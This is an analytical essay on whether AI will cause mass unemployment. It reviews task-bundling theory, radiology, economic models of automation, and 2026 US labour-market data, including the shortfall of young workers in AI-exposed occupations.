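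Firms may stop checking AI work before they should. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI-written brief, which contains two wrong figures. One spends 34 minutes and corrects them. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, leaving the errors in. The second analyst looks more productive until someone uses the figures and the errors show.

By August 2026, Anthropic's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Reading everything the agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half their working week. Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. People are the bottleneck at Anthropic, so employees who can direct and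 judge the agents' work are valuable.

The need for humans to review AI's work does not protect every job. GDPval's formula leaves out the time that managers already spend reviewing the work of junior staff. A manager who has to review a draft either way loses little by getting it from an AI, which puts the job of the junior who used to write it at risk. Junior staff have made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hires as its agents have taken on more work.

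AI could also do the checking. Lijo tested an AI reviewer on short briefs with figures from company filings. When he told it the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked far fewer figures and missed an error in 22.5% of the briefs. He tested only one model on one kind of document, where the right answer was in the filings. For work of that sort, an AI checker given an accurate error rate could do much of the checking that people would otherwise do. It would help less with the clerk's decision about whom to pay late, because no document contains the answer.

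### The shrinking list

Earlier lists of what AI cannot do have not lasted well. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles, designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, that require working out a new rule from a few examples. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. AI largely solved both in 2026. Anthropic found a similar pattern when it studied its own staff. They kept work that called for "taste" for themselves, but as the models improved, they changed which tasks they kept.

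The usual reply is that these tests are self-contained. A puzzle or mathematics problem has a right answer and comes with everything needed to solve it, so it doesn't depend on recent events in an office. The essayist compares researchers who rely on such tests to someone searching under a streetlight because the light is there. Problems whose answers a computer can check are the easiest to build tests from and to train on, so rapid progress on them is weak evidence that AI has the clerk's other abilities.

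This is a fair reply, but if people call an ability self-contained as soon as AI acquires it, the list of missing abilities can never be empty. Comparing models on ordinary computer work avoids some of this problem. Hu and colleagues tested six models on such work. The success rate rose by nearly 80 percentage points from the weakest model to the strongest, but the share of runs in which a model noticed its own earlier mistake rose by only 17.5. That supports the view that noticing mistakes improves more slowly than doing tasks. The researchers also found that training helps. After a small model practiced recovering from errors, its recovery rate rose by ten points, although it still never repaired mistakes that were 20 or more steps old.

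The essayist and McCrory both make claims specific enough for later evidence to disprove. In mid-2026 no model was close to 90% on any of the ten tests of realistic work that the essayist lists, so scores well above 90% on repeated attempts would undercut the essay's main claim. 凤凰网 gives two signs that would count against McCrory if they appeared by July 2027. One is unemployment rising faster in the most exposed occupations than in the rest. The other is a fall in the value of expertise. If beginners start to get results as good as those of experts directing the same agents, human judgment will no longer be what limits the agents.

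## The case that most jobs would outlast the automation of their tasks

Many economists who doubt that mass unemployment is coming do not assume that AI will stay weak. In *The task is not the job*, an essay in his newsletter Silicon Continent, Garicano assumes that Amodei is right about the technology and that a prompt can now do what used to take a junior analyst. He still expects most jobs to survive, because firms pay for bundles of tasks and rarely for a single task. He concludes that AI will not cause mass unemployment in rich countries that can afford the transition.

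The journalist Ezra Klein, in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen*, found economists "quite skeptical" of mass joblessness. But the panel of economists described in Weldon's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* expected AI to change the job market and could not say whether it would cause unemployment.

### What holds a job together

Garicano calls a job a weak bundle if a task can easily be separated from the rest of it, so that a machine does the task and the human job shrinks. In a strong bundle, the task is hard to separate, so the worker keeps the whole job and uses the machine for part of it. Travel agents mostly had a weak bundle. Customers could search for flights and buy tickets online, and employment of travel agents is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak. The agents who stayed moved into planning expensive trips, and average weekly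 earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

Three things make a bundle strong, according to Garicano. They would not all survive an AI that could do every task in the job.

| What holds the tasks together | Example | Would it stop an AI that could do every task? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody knows in advance which tasks a customer will need | A routine call about a bug turns into a tangled problem with the account | No, the AI could take the whole call |
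| Doing one task improves another | A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better | No, the AI could do both |
| Nobody can tell whose work caused a failure | AI drafts an audit, an accountant signs it, and it turns out to be wrong | Yes, while the law and clients want a person to blame |

His co-author Wu studied a Chinese customer-service company that had used a specialised model for two years. It still needed people to notice what callers were not saying outright and to avoid exchanges that could end up on social media. A manager there said that separating the delicate work from the routine work would mean switching constantly between AI and people. Garicano uses this as evidence for bundling, but it also supports the missing-abilities view, because the company would have no reason to switch if the AI could handle the delicate calls.

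Bundles of tasks can also be split up. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk Garicano gave in July, describes this as the real threat to workers. If it gets easier to coordinate people and AI, AI takes more of the tasks, more people can do the little that is left, and pay collapses. Even a strong bundle may protect only the person at the top. In the model in Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), the expert's job can survive while the less expert role that used to handle the automated task disappears. This would produce a shortage of entry-level jobs without much unemployment.

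The biggest weakness of the theory is that it's easy to call a bundle strong after the job has survived. Testing it requires sorting occupations into strong and weak bundles before AI reaches them. Garicano acknowledges a lack of good research on which bundles will survive, and *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) states that direct evidence on how AI changes bundles in real projects is limited.

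### What happened to radiologists

Radiology is the standard example of a job that survived a prediction that it would disappear. In the ten years after Hinton's warning, the number of working radiologists in the US grew by about 10%, according to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days.

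Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* counts over 700 radiology models that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared for sale. In 2017, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most of these models look for one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover part of a day's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of scans. Accuracy can also fall by up to 20 percentage points when a model runs on scans from a different hospital. One radiologist described a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

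Researchers who followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that reading images took only 36% of their time. The rest included supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching, and checking whether doctors had ordered the right scan. A reader commented under the Works in Progress essay that the 36% understates how much an ordinary radiologist reads, because the other 64% includes meals and hands-on procedures that only some radiologists perform.

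Works in Progress gives three reasons why radiologists still have jobs, and only one of them is bundling. The other two are a missing ability, because the models perform poorly in real hospitals, and slow adoption, because regulators and insurers are reluctant to let software work alone. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" right now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, which quotes him, says that AI isn't ready to do so at scale. Whether rules or the software's limits are protecting many of these jobs depends on which of them is right. Radiology is good evidence that a task can be automated without the job disappearing, but it doesn't show which of the explanations is correct.

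### Weak links

McCrory used weak links, the essential tasks that hold back output, to explain Claude's small effect on employment. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, state the idea mathematically. Their model combines tasks using a number σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. With two tasks, A and B, and σ = 0.5, total output is

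1 / (1/A + 1/B)

If A and B are both 1, output is 0.5. If machines raise A tenfold, output rises to 0.91. If they raise A without limit, output only approaches 1. Beyond that, output can grow only if people do more of B or machines learn to do it. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate.

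Jones and Tonetti also simulated the next few decades. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These results are preliminary, and the researchers asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a step they call "heroic".

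The same reasoning applies within one person's job. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, model a job as a set of tasks whose qualities multiply. The name refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, an example of one bad part ruining the whole product. Suppose a worker has eight hours for two tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Four hours on each gives an output of 4 × 4 = 16. If a machine does one task at a quality of 3, the worker can spend all eight hours on the other, and output rises to 3 × 8 = 24, even though the machine does its task less well than the worker did.

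If AI takes over *k* of *n* tasks, output rises as long as the AI's quality is more than ((*n* − *k*)/*n*)^((*n* − *k*)/*k*) of the worker's. This threshold is 39% for one task out of ten and 77% for nine out of ten. The thresholds are low because, in the model, doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality. That assumption is generous, since a doctor who spends an hour on a diagnosis instead of half an hour is unlikely to be right twice as often.

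The model also implies that a worker is no longer needed once AI does the last task, as at the translation agency. The economist Alex Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that firms therefore have the most reason to automate jobs made up of few tasks. Suppose automating one task costs $10 million. The firm saves the worker's whole salary if that was the only task left, but still has to pay it if the worker has 19 others. For this reason Imas worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants are more exposed to AI.

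### When higher productivity creates jobs

Whether more productive workers keep their jobs depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. Suppose AI doubles output per worker and the price halves. If *e* is constant, sales are multiplied by 2^*e*. Since each worker produces twice as much, the number of workers is multiplied by 2^*e* / 2, or 2^(*e* − 1). If output per worker rises tenfold and the price falls to a tenth, the multiplier is 10^(*e* − 1).

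| Elasticity *e* | Sales after the price halves | Workers, if output per worker doubles | Workers, if it rises tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | × 1 | × 0.5 | × 0.1 |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | × 0.32 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 | × 3.16 |

At the translation agency, the elasticity *e* was 1. If it had been 0.5, the agency would have lost 29 of its 100 translators when output per translator doubled. If it had been 1.5, the agency would have hired 41 more.

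The formula assumes that customers get the whole saving. If the firm keeps some of it as profit, or if wages are only part of its costs, the price falls by less, and the firm may cut jobs even though demand is elastic. For example, suppose output per worker doubles but the price falls by only a quarter. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by 54%, and the firm needs only 77% of its workers.

Radiology went through something like this when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Patients saved mostly time rather than money. For emergency patients who had gone home, the median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists became 27% more productive at plain X-rays and 98% more productive at CT scans within a year. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%. This would more than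 offset a 27% gain in productivity but not a 98% gain, so the effect on jobs would have depended on the mix of scans. The comparison is rough because the productivity figures are from Canada and the scan figures are from the United States. Since then, an ageing population has also increased demand for scans, so better technology doesn't explain all the growth in radiology jobs.

For most occupations, nobody knows the elasticity. Imas, who is also director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that economists don't have the data. Without it, they can't use the formula to predict whether AI will create or destroy jobs in an occupation.

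### Where displaced workers might go

If demand for a product is inelastic, automating the work shrinks the occupation, but customers spend the money they save on something else. In 1900 about 40% of American workers were farmers, and now fewer than 2% are. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects a similar move into what he calls the relational sector, which includes teachers, nurses, therapists and hospitality workers, and where the person doing the work is part of what the customer is paying for. In an experiment, he and a colleague had people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised a print's value by 44% if a person had made it, but by only 21% if AI had. This shows that some buyers care who made a picture, but it's weak evidence that millions of office workers could find work this way. Imas doesn't claim that workers will keep their current share of national income, and he thinks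 his account fits rich countries best.

People may also get tasks that didn't exist before. Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that new tasks have historically offset the jobs lost to automation. Software engineers now write less code but spend more time deciding what AI should write, checking its code and fitting it into products.

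Displaced workers don't always find equally good work. Imas gave Patel the example of telephone operators, whose jobs were automated over about 20 years from 1920. Most found other work, but at lower pay. Klein thinks governments might handle 8 million displaced workers worse than 80 million, because the larger disaster would force them to act.

### Why adoption is slow

Even useful AI takes time to spread, and in medicine the law is a major reason. The FDA clears tools that assist a doctor if they perform as well as tools already on sale. For a tool that works without a doctor, the developer must also prove that it will reject any scan it can't read reliably. Developers need new approval whenever they retrain a model, so hospital software lags behind the best AI. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many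 malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, and one insurer calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

Insurers' payments determine which imaging AI spreads, and hospitals short of radiologists buy it to handle more scans rather than to replace staff, according to a company report summarised in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026). Adoption can be much faster where nobody needs a licence and a single mistake does little harm. In content moderation, for example, machines make 94% of decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram.

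Firms may also have to reorder whole processes before AI saves them much. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, found that AI tends to take over runs of neighbouring steps, and that people use it less when the steps it can do are scattered among steps it can't. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make slow adoption central to their essay "AI as Normal Technology" and expect the effects of AI to take decades. The labour economist Guy Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects the overall change to take "years and probably decades", with sudden change in some occupations.

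Amodei's objection that slow adoption only buys time is a good one, since laws change and firms eventually reorganise. But Garicano thinks the need for human authority will be a much longer-lasting obstacle. Contracts never cover everything, so somebody must be able to decide the rest. A building contract may set a completion date without saying what happens if the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. People accept a manager's decision partly because they can sue, fire or blame the manager if it goes wrong. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle gain this kind of authority, but the courts, licences and company registers that support human authority took centuries to build.

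This is probably the part of his case that will hold up longest, but it is little help in predicting how many people firms will need. One manager could be accountable for the work of a hundred AI agents that replaced a hundred employees.

### What if AI could do every task?

The strongest objection to this view is that an AI able to do every task, including any new ones, would leave no weak links. Restrepo (2025) argues in *We Won't be Missed* that, as computing power grows, the economy would then automate all the work that limits growth. People might keep some inessential work, but wages would approach the cost of the machines, as Korinek also argues, and workers' share of national income would approach zero.

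The best-known reply is that people will always want some things from other people. The economist Phil Trammell gives a mathematical version of it in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human services. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people only 1. But as K grows, the person gets so close to 10 that more machine-made goods add almost nothing, while human services stay scarce. Eventually nearly all spending goes to people.

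Trammell still thinks the reply probably fails. Other things will stay scarce too, such as land, natural beaches and patented products. Human services also take up time that people might prefer to spend on better things made by machines. And machines will keep producing new things to want. He told Patel to imagine a Mongolian of the distant past predicting that people would soon have enough horses, yurts and yogurt and would spend the rest of their money on singers, when in fact they found other things to buy. This is a strong answer, though it depends on a guess about what people will want.

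A better reply is that workers' share of income can fall without workers losing their jobs. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while workers' share of income falls from 60% to 10%. Their total income still rises by two-thirds. Trammell thinks wages could rise in this way, but also that they could fall to zero. The objection is therefore a good argument that workers could lose most of their economic power, but a weaker one that they would be out of work. It also depends on an AI that can do everything, so it supports Amodei's forecast only if such an AI spreads through the economy before May 2030.

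### How to tell this view from the missing-abilities view

The two views are hard to tell apart today, since both predict low unemployment and both imply that people will keep the work AI does badly. They differ on what happens once AI does that work well. Testing them would require an occupation with a strong bundle in which AI can do nearly all the tasks reliably and without help, at firms that have had several years to reorganise. If employment at those firms stays about the same relative to similar firms without such AI, missing abilities can't be what saved the jobs. If it falls as the AI becomes reliable, the missing abilities were protecting the workers, not the bundle.

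Customer service may be a better test of whether jobs outlast the automation of their tasks than radiology or freelance translation. Radiology's tools still cover only part of the work, and a freelance translator often sells a single task. If AI learns to recognise what customer-service callers leave unsaid, and companies like the one Wu studied keep their human agents anyway, Garicano will have been right.

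## Whether job losses have begun: the labour-market data

US national labour-market totals show almost no sign that AI is displacing workers on a large scale. Payroll records do show a shortfall of workers in their early twenties in occupations exposed to AI, but economists disagree about how large it is and whether AI caused it.

### The national figures

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026 after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). The unemployment rate fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, with 6.9 million people unemployed. A year earlier, the rate was 4.5%, with 7.8 million unemployed.

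The job count comes from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a separate survey of about 60,000 households, and both are noisy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change in the job count as statistically significant only if it is about 122,000 or more. A loss of 6,000 therefore isn't clearly different from zero, or even from the gain of 90,000 that economists had expected.

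The unemployment rate may have fallen in November partly because some unemployed people gave up looking for work. In October, 7.07 million people were unemployed in a labour force of 170.68 million, a rate of 4.14%. The labour force then shrank by about 178,000. If all of those people had been unemployed and stopped looking, the rate would have dropped to 4.04% without anybody finding a job. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, puts the actual rate at 4.03%, so people giving up could explain nearly all of the fall. But the household survey cannot reliably detect a change in employment smaller than about 650,000, and Berger thinks the November changes were mostly noise around a slow recovery.

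Rainey also reported that the labour force had shrunk by 1 million over the year, which would be more worrying, but that number is probably an artefact of how the Bureau updates its population estimates. Each January it adopts new estimates but leaves the earlier months unchanged. BLS's *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026) shows that the latest change would have cut the December 2025 labour force by 1.4 million, with no effect on the unemployment rate. Berger used the Bureau's experimental series, which corrects the earlier months, and found that the labour force had grown by 337,000, compared with more than 1 million the year before. The fall in unemployment from 4.5% to 4.0% therefore seems to be real.

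Some displaced workers could be missing from the unemployment rate. In October, 6 million people outside the labour force said they wanted a job. Counting all of them as unemployed would raise the rate to about 7.4%. Adding the 4.8 million who were working part time because they could not get full-time hours would raise it to about 10.1%, but a measure this broad is well above the ordinary rate even in good years, so it cannot be compared with Amodei's 10%. The number of people who want a job but aren't looking changed little in October, so there is no sign that the rate is missing job losses because more people have given up looking for work.

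The table gives the forecast in numbers of people, assuming the labour force stays at 170.5 million. The last column spreads the increase evenly over the 42 months from November 2026 to May 2030, when Amodei's forecast period ends.

| Unemployment rate | People unemployed | Increase from November 2026 | Increase per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.0% | 6.9 million | none | none |
| 10% | 17.1 million | 10.2 million | 240,000 |
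| 20% | 34.1 million | 27.2 million | 650,000 |

Over the past year the number of unemployed people fell by an average of about 75,000 a month.

Slow job growth is currently poor evidence that AI is displacing workers. Berger argues that so few people are joining the labour force that a few tens of thousands of new jobs a month are enough to keep unemployment steady, and he blames immigration policy for much of the coming squeeze on labour supply. The industry data don't show a white-collar collapse either. Professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, added 269,000 jobs in the year to October, but the information industry, which includes publishing and much of software, lost 33,000 between August and October.

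Pay is the weakest part of the national data. Hourly earnings rose by 3.0% over the year to November while prices rose by 3.7%, so an average hour's pay bought less. Korinek expects falling wages to be the main long-run effect of AI that can do most work. But high inflation can also cut real pay, so a test for AI's influence has to compare workers exposed to AI with others.

### What payroll records show about young workers

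The best-known comparison of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing over 26 million US workers. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, and matched each employee's job title to a standard occupation.

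The economists then ranked occupations by exposure and divided them into five groups. Their main measure, from the early study of exposure to GPT-4, rates each task in an occupation by whether a language model could halve the time it takes. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone and half if it would need extra software. Their starting point was November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

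| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| All workers | +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Workers aged 35–40 | +11% |
| Workers aged 22–25 | −2% |
| Workers aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Workers aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that there is no sign of widespread displacement. Their headline figure, a 19% employment shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations, comes from the last two rows. For every 100 of these workers in 2022, there are now 89, but there would be 110 if their employment had kept pace with the less exposed occupations. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

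The 19% is a relative figure, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Firms have mostly hired fewer of them. Since 2022 the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, while hiring rates in the two groups have diverged. This matches the early stages of Amodei's forecast, in which employers stop opening positions before they replace anyone.

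A fall in hiring would show up first among the young whatever its cause. People leave the 22–25 age group within four years, so nearly everyone in it in June 2026 had entered it since ChatGPT's release. If firms stop recruiting, the number of employed people in this group falls quickly, while the number of employed 45-year-olds hardly changes. A gap between young and old workers is therefore weak evidence about AI, and comparing jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same age group gives better evidence.

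The economists also checked how people were using AI in each occupation. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over the task or works on it with the model. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in how often people hand over tasks. The effect shrank steadily with age. Occupations where people mostly work with Claude showed no such decline, and employment in them rose slightly faster for workers over 40. This is the study's most direct evidence that AI has played a part, because the effects of other possible causes, such as higher interest rates, would not obviously vary with how people use Claude.

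Young workers may suffer most because of the kind of knowledge they bring. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach from a textbook, such as accounting rules. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, such as knowing when a client is about to leave. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The result for codified knowledge is weaker, because the economists measure such knowledge largely by how much education a job requires, and the result loses statistical significance once they account for the share of graduates in each occupation.

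Firms have not cut the pay of the young workers they still employ. Base pay changed similarly in jobs more and less exposed to AI, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

### How far to trust the 19%

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and list several reasons for caution. Education affects the result most. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 18 percentage points more in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved this gap to 9 points. In a second sample, of firms present since 2021, the same adjustment cut the gap from 19 points to 6, and it was no longer statistically significant.

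It is unclear which estimate is right. If the job market for graduates got worse for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the pandemic's damage to schooling, the adjusted figure is better. If AI is good at exactly what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the economists are trying to measure. The economists treat the two figures as the ends of a range. The gap between more and less exposed jobs also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, which is some evidence for the larger figure.

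The result also depends on how the economists calculate it. Earlier versions of the study led with an estimate that compared young workers within the same firm, which put the decline at 13% in July 2025 and 16% that September. The new version leads with a simpler estimate of 19%. After the economists improved how they match job titles to occupations, the within-firm estimates pointed in the same direction but became less stable. Because the versions lead with different measures, the rise from 13% to 19% overstates how fast the gap grew. Measured the same way at both dates, the gap grew from 15% to 19%.

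The most serious doubt is about the sample. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and the sample contains more exposed occupations than the economy does. The economists compared the ADP data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data and 2 points in the government survey. The ADP figure is well outside the survey's margin of error, which runs from a 5.5-point gap to a small gain for exposed workers.

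ADP and the survey disagree mostly about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing much better than others. In professional, information and financial services they almost agree, with gaps of 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. Some of the disagreement may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey, which particularly affect the figures for education, health and public administration. Without weights, the survey's overall gap widens from 2 points to 5. The shortfall is therefore probably real in office industries, but there is little reason to apply the 19% figure to every young worker in an exposed job.

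Even the 19% shortfall would have a limited effect on the national unemployment rate. Workers aged 22–25 are under a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Applying these shares to all 163.6 million employed Americans gives a generous estimate of 9.3 million young people in exposed jobs. A relative fall of 21 points would then mean about 2 million missing jobs. If all 2 million people were unemployed, they would account for 1.1 points of the 4.0% unemployment rate, or about 0.2 points if the true gap were a sixth as large, as the government survey suggests. Many of them are also working in other jobs. The low national rate is therefore not evidence against the shortfall, which is far from mass unemployment.

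### Other studies of exposed workers

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a study by Anthropic economists, tested whether unemployment had risen faster in the occupations most exposed to AI. Its measure of exposure combines what language models could do with what people use Claude for, and gives more weight to automated use. In March, Axios reported that the economists had found "limited evidence" of any effect (*Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector*, 2026). McCrory repeated the comparison in July with newer official data and got the same result, according to 凤凰网. He also noted that job advertisements for software engineers had been recovering since May 2025, faster than job advertisements in general.

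This contradicts the Stanford study less than it seems to. Official surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so comparing unemployment between occupations misses people who leave university and never find a first job. In October, 778,000 unemployed people were looking for their first job. McCrory accepts that young people have found it harder to get work in exposed occupations. He thinks the evidence is too weak to blame AI for all of it, because the US has been through its largest cooling of the labour market outside a recession, and such slowdowns hurt people at the start of their careers first.

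*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using data on how people use Claude. It found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by 6.7% after 2023. Edlich and Slok suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. This explanation is doubtful because the fall was 24.3% for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter, while top earners showed no significant effect, even though highly paid office workers are among the heaviest users of AI. Low-paid workers had also received unusually large raises during the labour shortages after the pandemic, and the end of those raises could produce the same pattern. The Stanford study found no comparable gap in base pay.

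In 2025, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale measured how quickly the mix of occupations was changing. They calculated what share of workers would have to change occupation to restore the mix of an earlier date, and compared the period since ChatGPT's release with the periods when office computers and the internet arrived. The mix was changing only slightly faster than in the internet's early years, and the change had begun before ChatGPT. This is good evidence against a sudden upheaval, but the kind of loss the Stanford economists describe would hardly affect the measure. If a million young people took jobs outside the exposed occupations, it would move by about 0.6 percentage points.

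In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Their 2025 paper found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and it ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. But the data end in 2024, before AI agents spread, and a study of people who already have jobs cannot show whether firms hired fewer new workers.

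Evidence from France looks more like the Stanford result. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Evidence from Canada gives less support to the idea that AI is responsible. A Statistics Canada study, reported by Head Topics in November, found no broad evidence that AI was substantially reducing hiring. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

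Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss two other American studies. A Census Bureau working paper, based on records that employers file with the government, also found fewer young people entering exposed industries, which makes it less likely that the pattern is limited to ADP's clients. Researchers at the California Policy Lab found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees, so reduced hiring may not be the only change.

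### Rival explanations

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) still connects weak hiring with high rates and inflation. The effect of higher rates could be mistaken for an effect of AI if the same occupations were sensitive to both, but the Stanford economists found that occupations more exposed to AI were less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is among the most sensitive and has little exposure to AI. Adjusting for sensitivity changed the gap among young workers only from 17.9 points to 17.8, and the gap kept growing after rates peaked. However, the economists' measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rises affected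 office work.

Firms may also have been correcting for too much hiring during the pandemic. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in exposed jobs rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. A correction should have stopped at the old level, unless firms overshot. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations also makes little difference to the result, which is hard to explain if the cause was over-hiring at technology companies.

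Remote work is harder to rule out, because the jobs that people can do from home are often the jobs that AI can help with. Firms may be reluctant to hire beginners whom nobody can train in person. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and fewer junior jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to their payroll data and still found a link with AI after accounting for remote work. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead. The disagreement is unresolved, so remote work remains a plausible partial cause of the fall in junior jobs.

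The number of firms using AI limits how much of the shortfall it could have caused. 凤凰网 reports that about a fifth of US firms now use AI. If these firms employed a fifth of young exposed workers, and other firms had changed nothing, they would have had to cut this group to about 95% below its expected size to produce a 19% shortfall. Firms that use AI are probably larger than average, but even if they employed half of these workers, the cut would have had to be 38%. For comparison, Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that the junior share of technical staff at Anthropic, which uses AI about as heavily as any company, has fallen by a third since early 2025, from 21% to 14%. The company also tripled in size, so it may well employ more juniors than before.

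AI could have a larger effect than this calculation allows. Many employees use AI that their employer hasn't formally adopted, and a firm may leave a post empty because it expects AI to do the work soon. Even so, AI is unlikely to explain the entire 19%, especially the part that appeared in 2023, when few firms had done much with it.

Companies' own explanations for layoffs are poor evidence of whether AI caused them. An executive whose company hired too many people or lost customers may tell investors that AI made the staff unnecessary, while one who did replace people with AI may not mention it. The Stanford economists avoid this problem by counting workers instead of relying on the reasons firms give. They find that young workers in AI-exposed jobs are not leaving or losing jobs at a higher rate, which is evidence against a hidden wave of AI layoffs in that group.

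### What each source could miss

A study that finds no effect may have been unable to detect one. The ranges in this table for the Stanford study and the American Community Survey are 95% confidence intervals, which account for chance but not for bias.

| Source | Result | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official survey of employers | Jobs down 6,000 in November | A change of up to about 120,000 jobs in one month |
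| Official survey of households | Unemployment at 4.0% | A change in employment of up to about 650,000 in one month |
| Stanford study, ages 22–25 | Exposed jobs 18 points behind | True gap between 11 and 25 points, or between 20 and none after adjusting for education |
| Stanford study, ages 50 and over | No significant gap | A relative loss of up to about 7 points |
| American Community Survey, ages 22–25 | Exposed jobs 2 points behind in 2024 | A gap of up to 5.5 points, and anything since 2024 |
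| Massenkoff and McCrory | No extra unemployment in exposed occupations | People who never got a first job |
| Yale Budget Lab | Mix of occupations changing slightly faster | Fewer juniors in an occupation that stays the same size |
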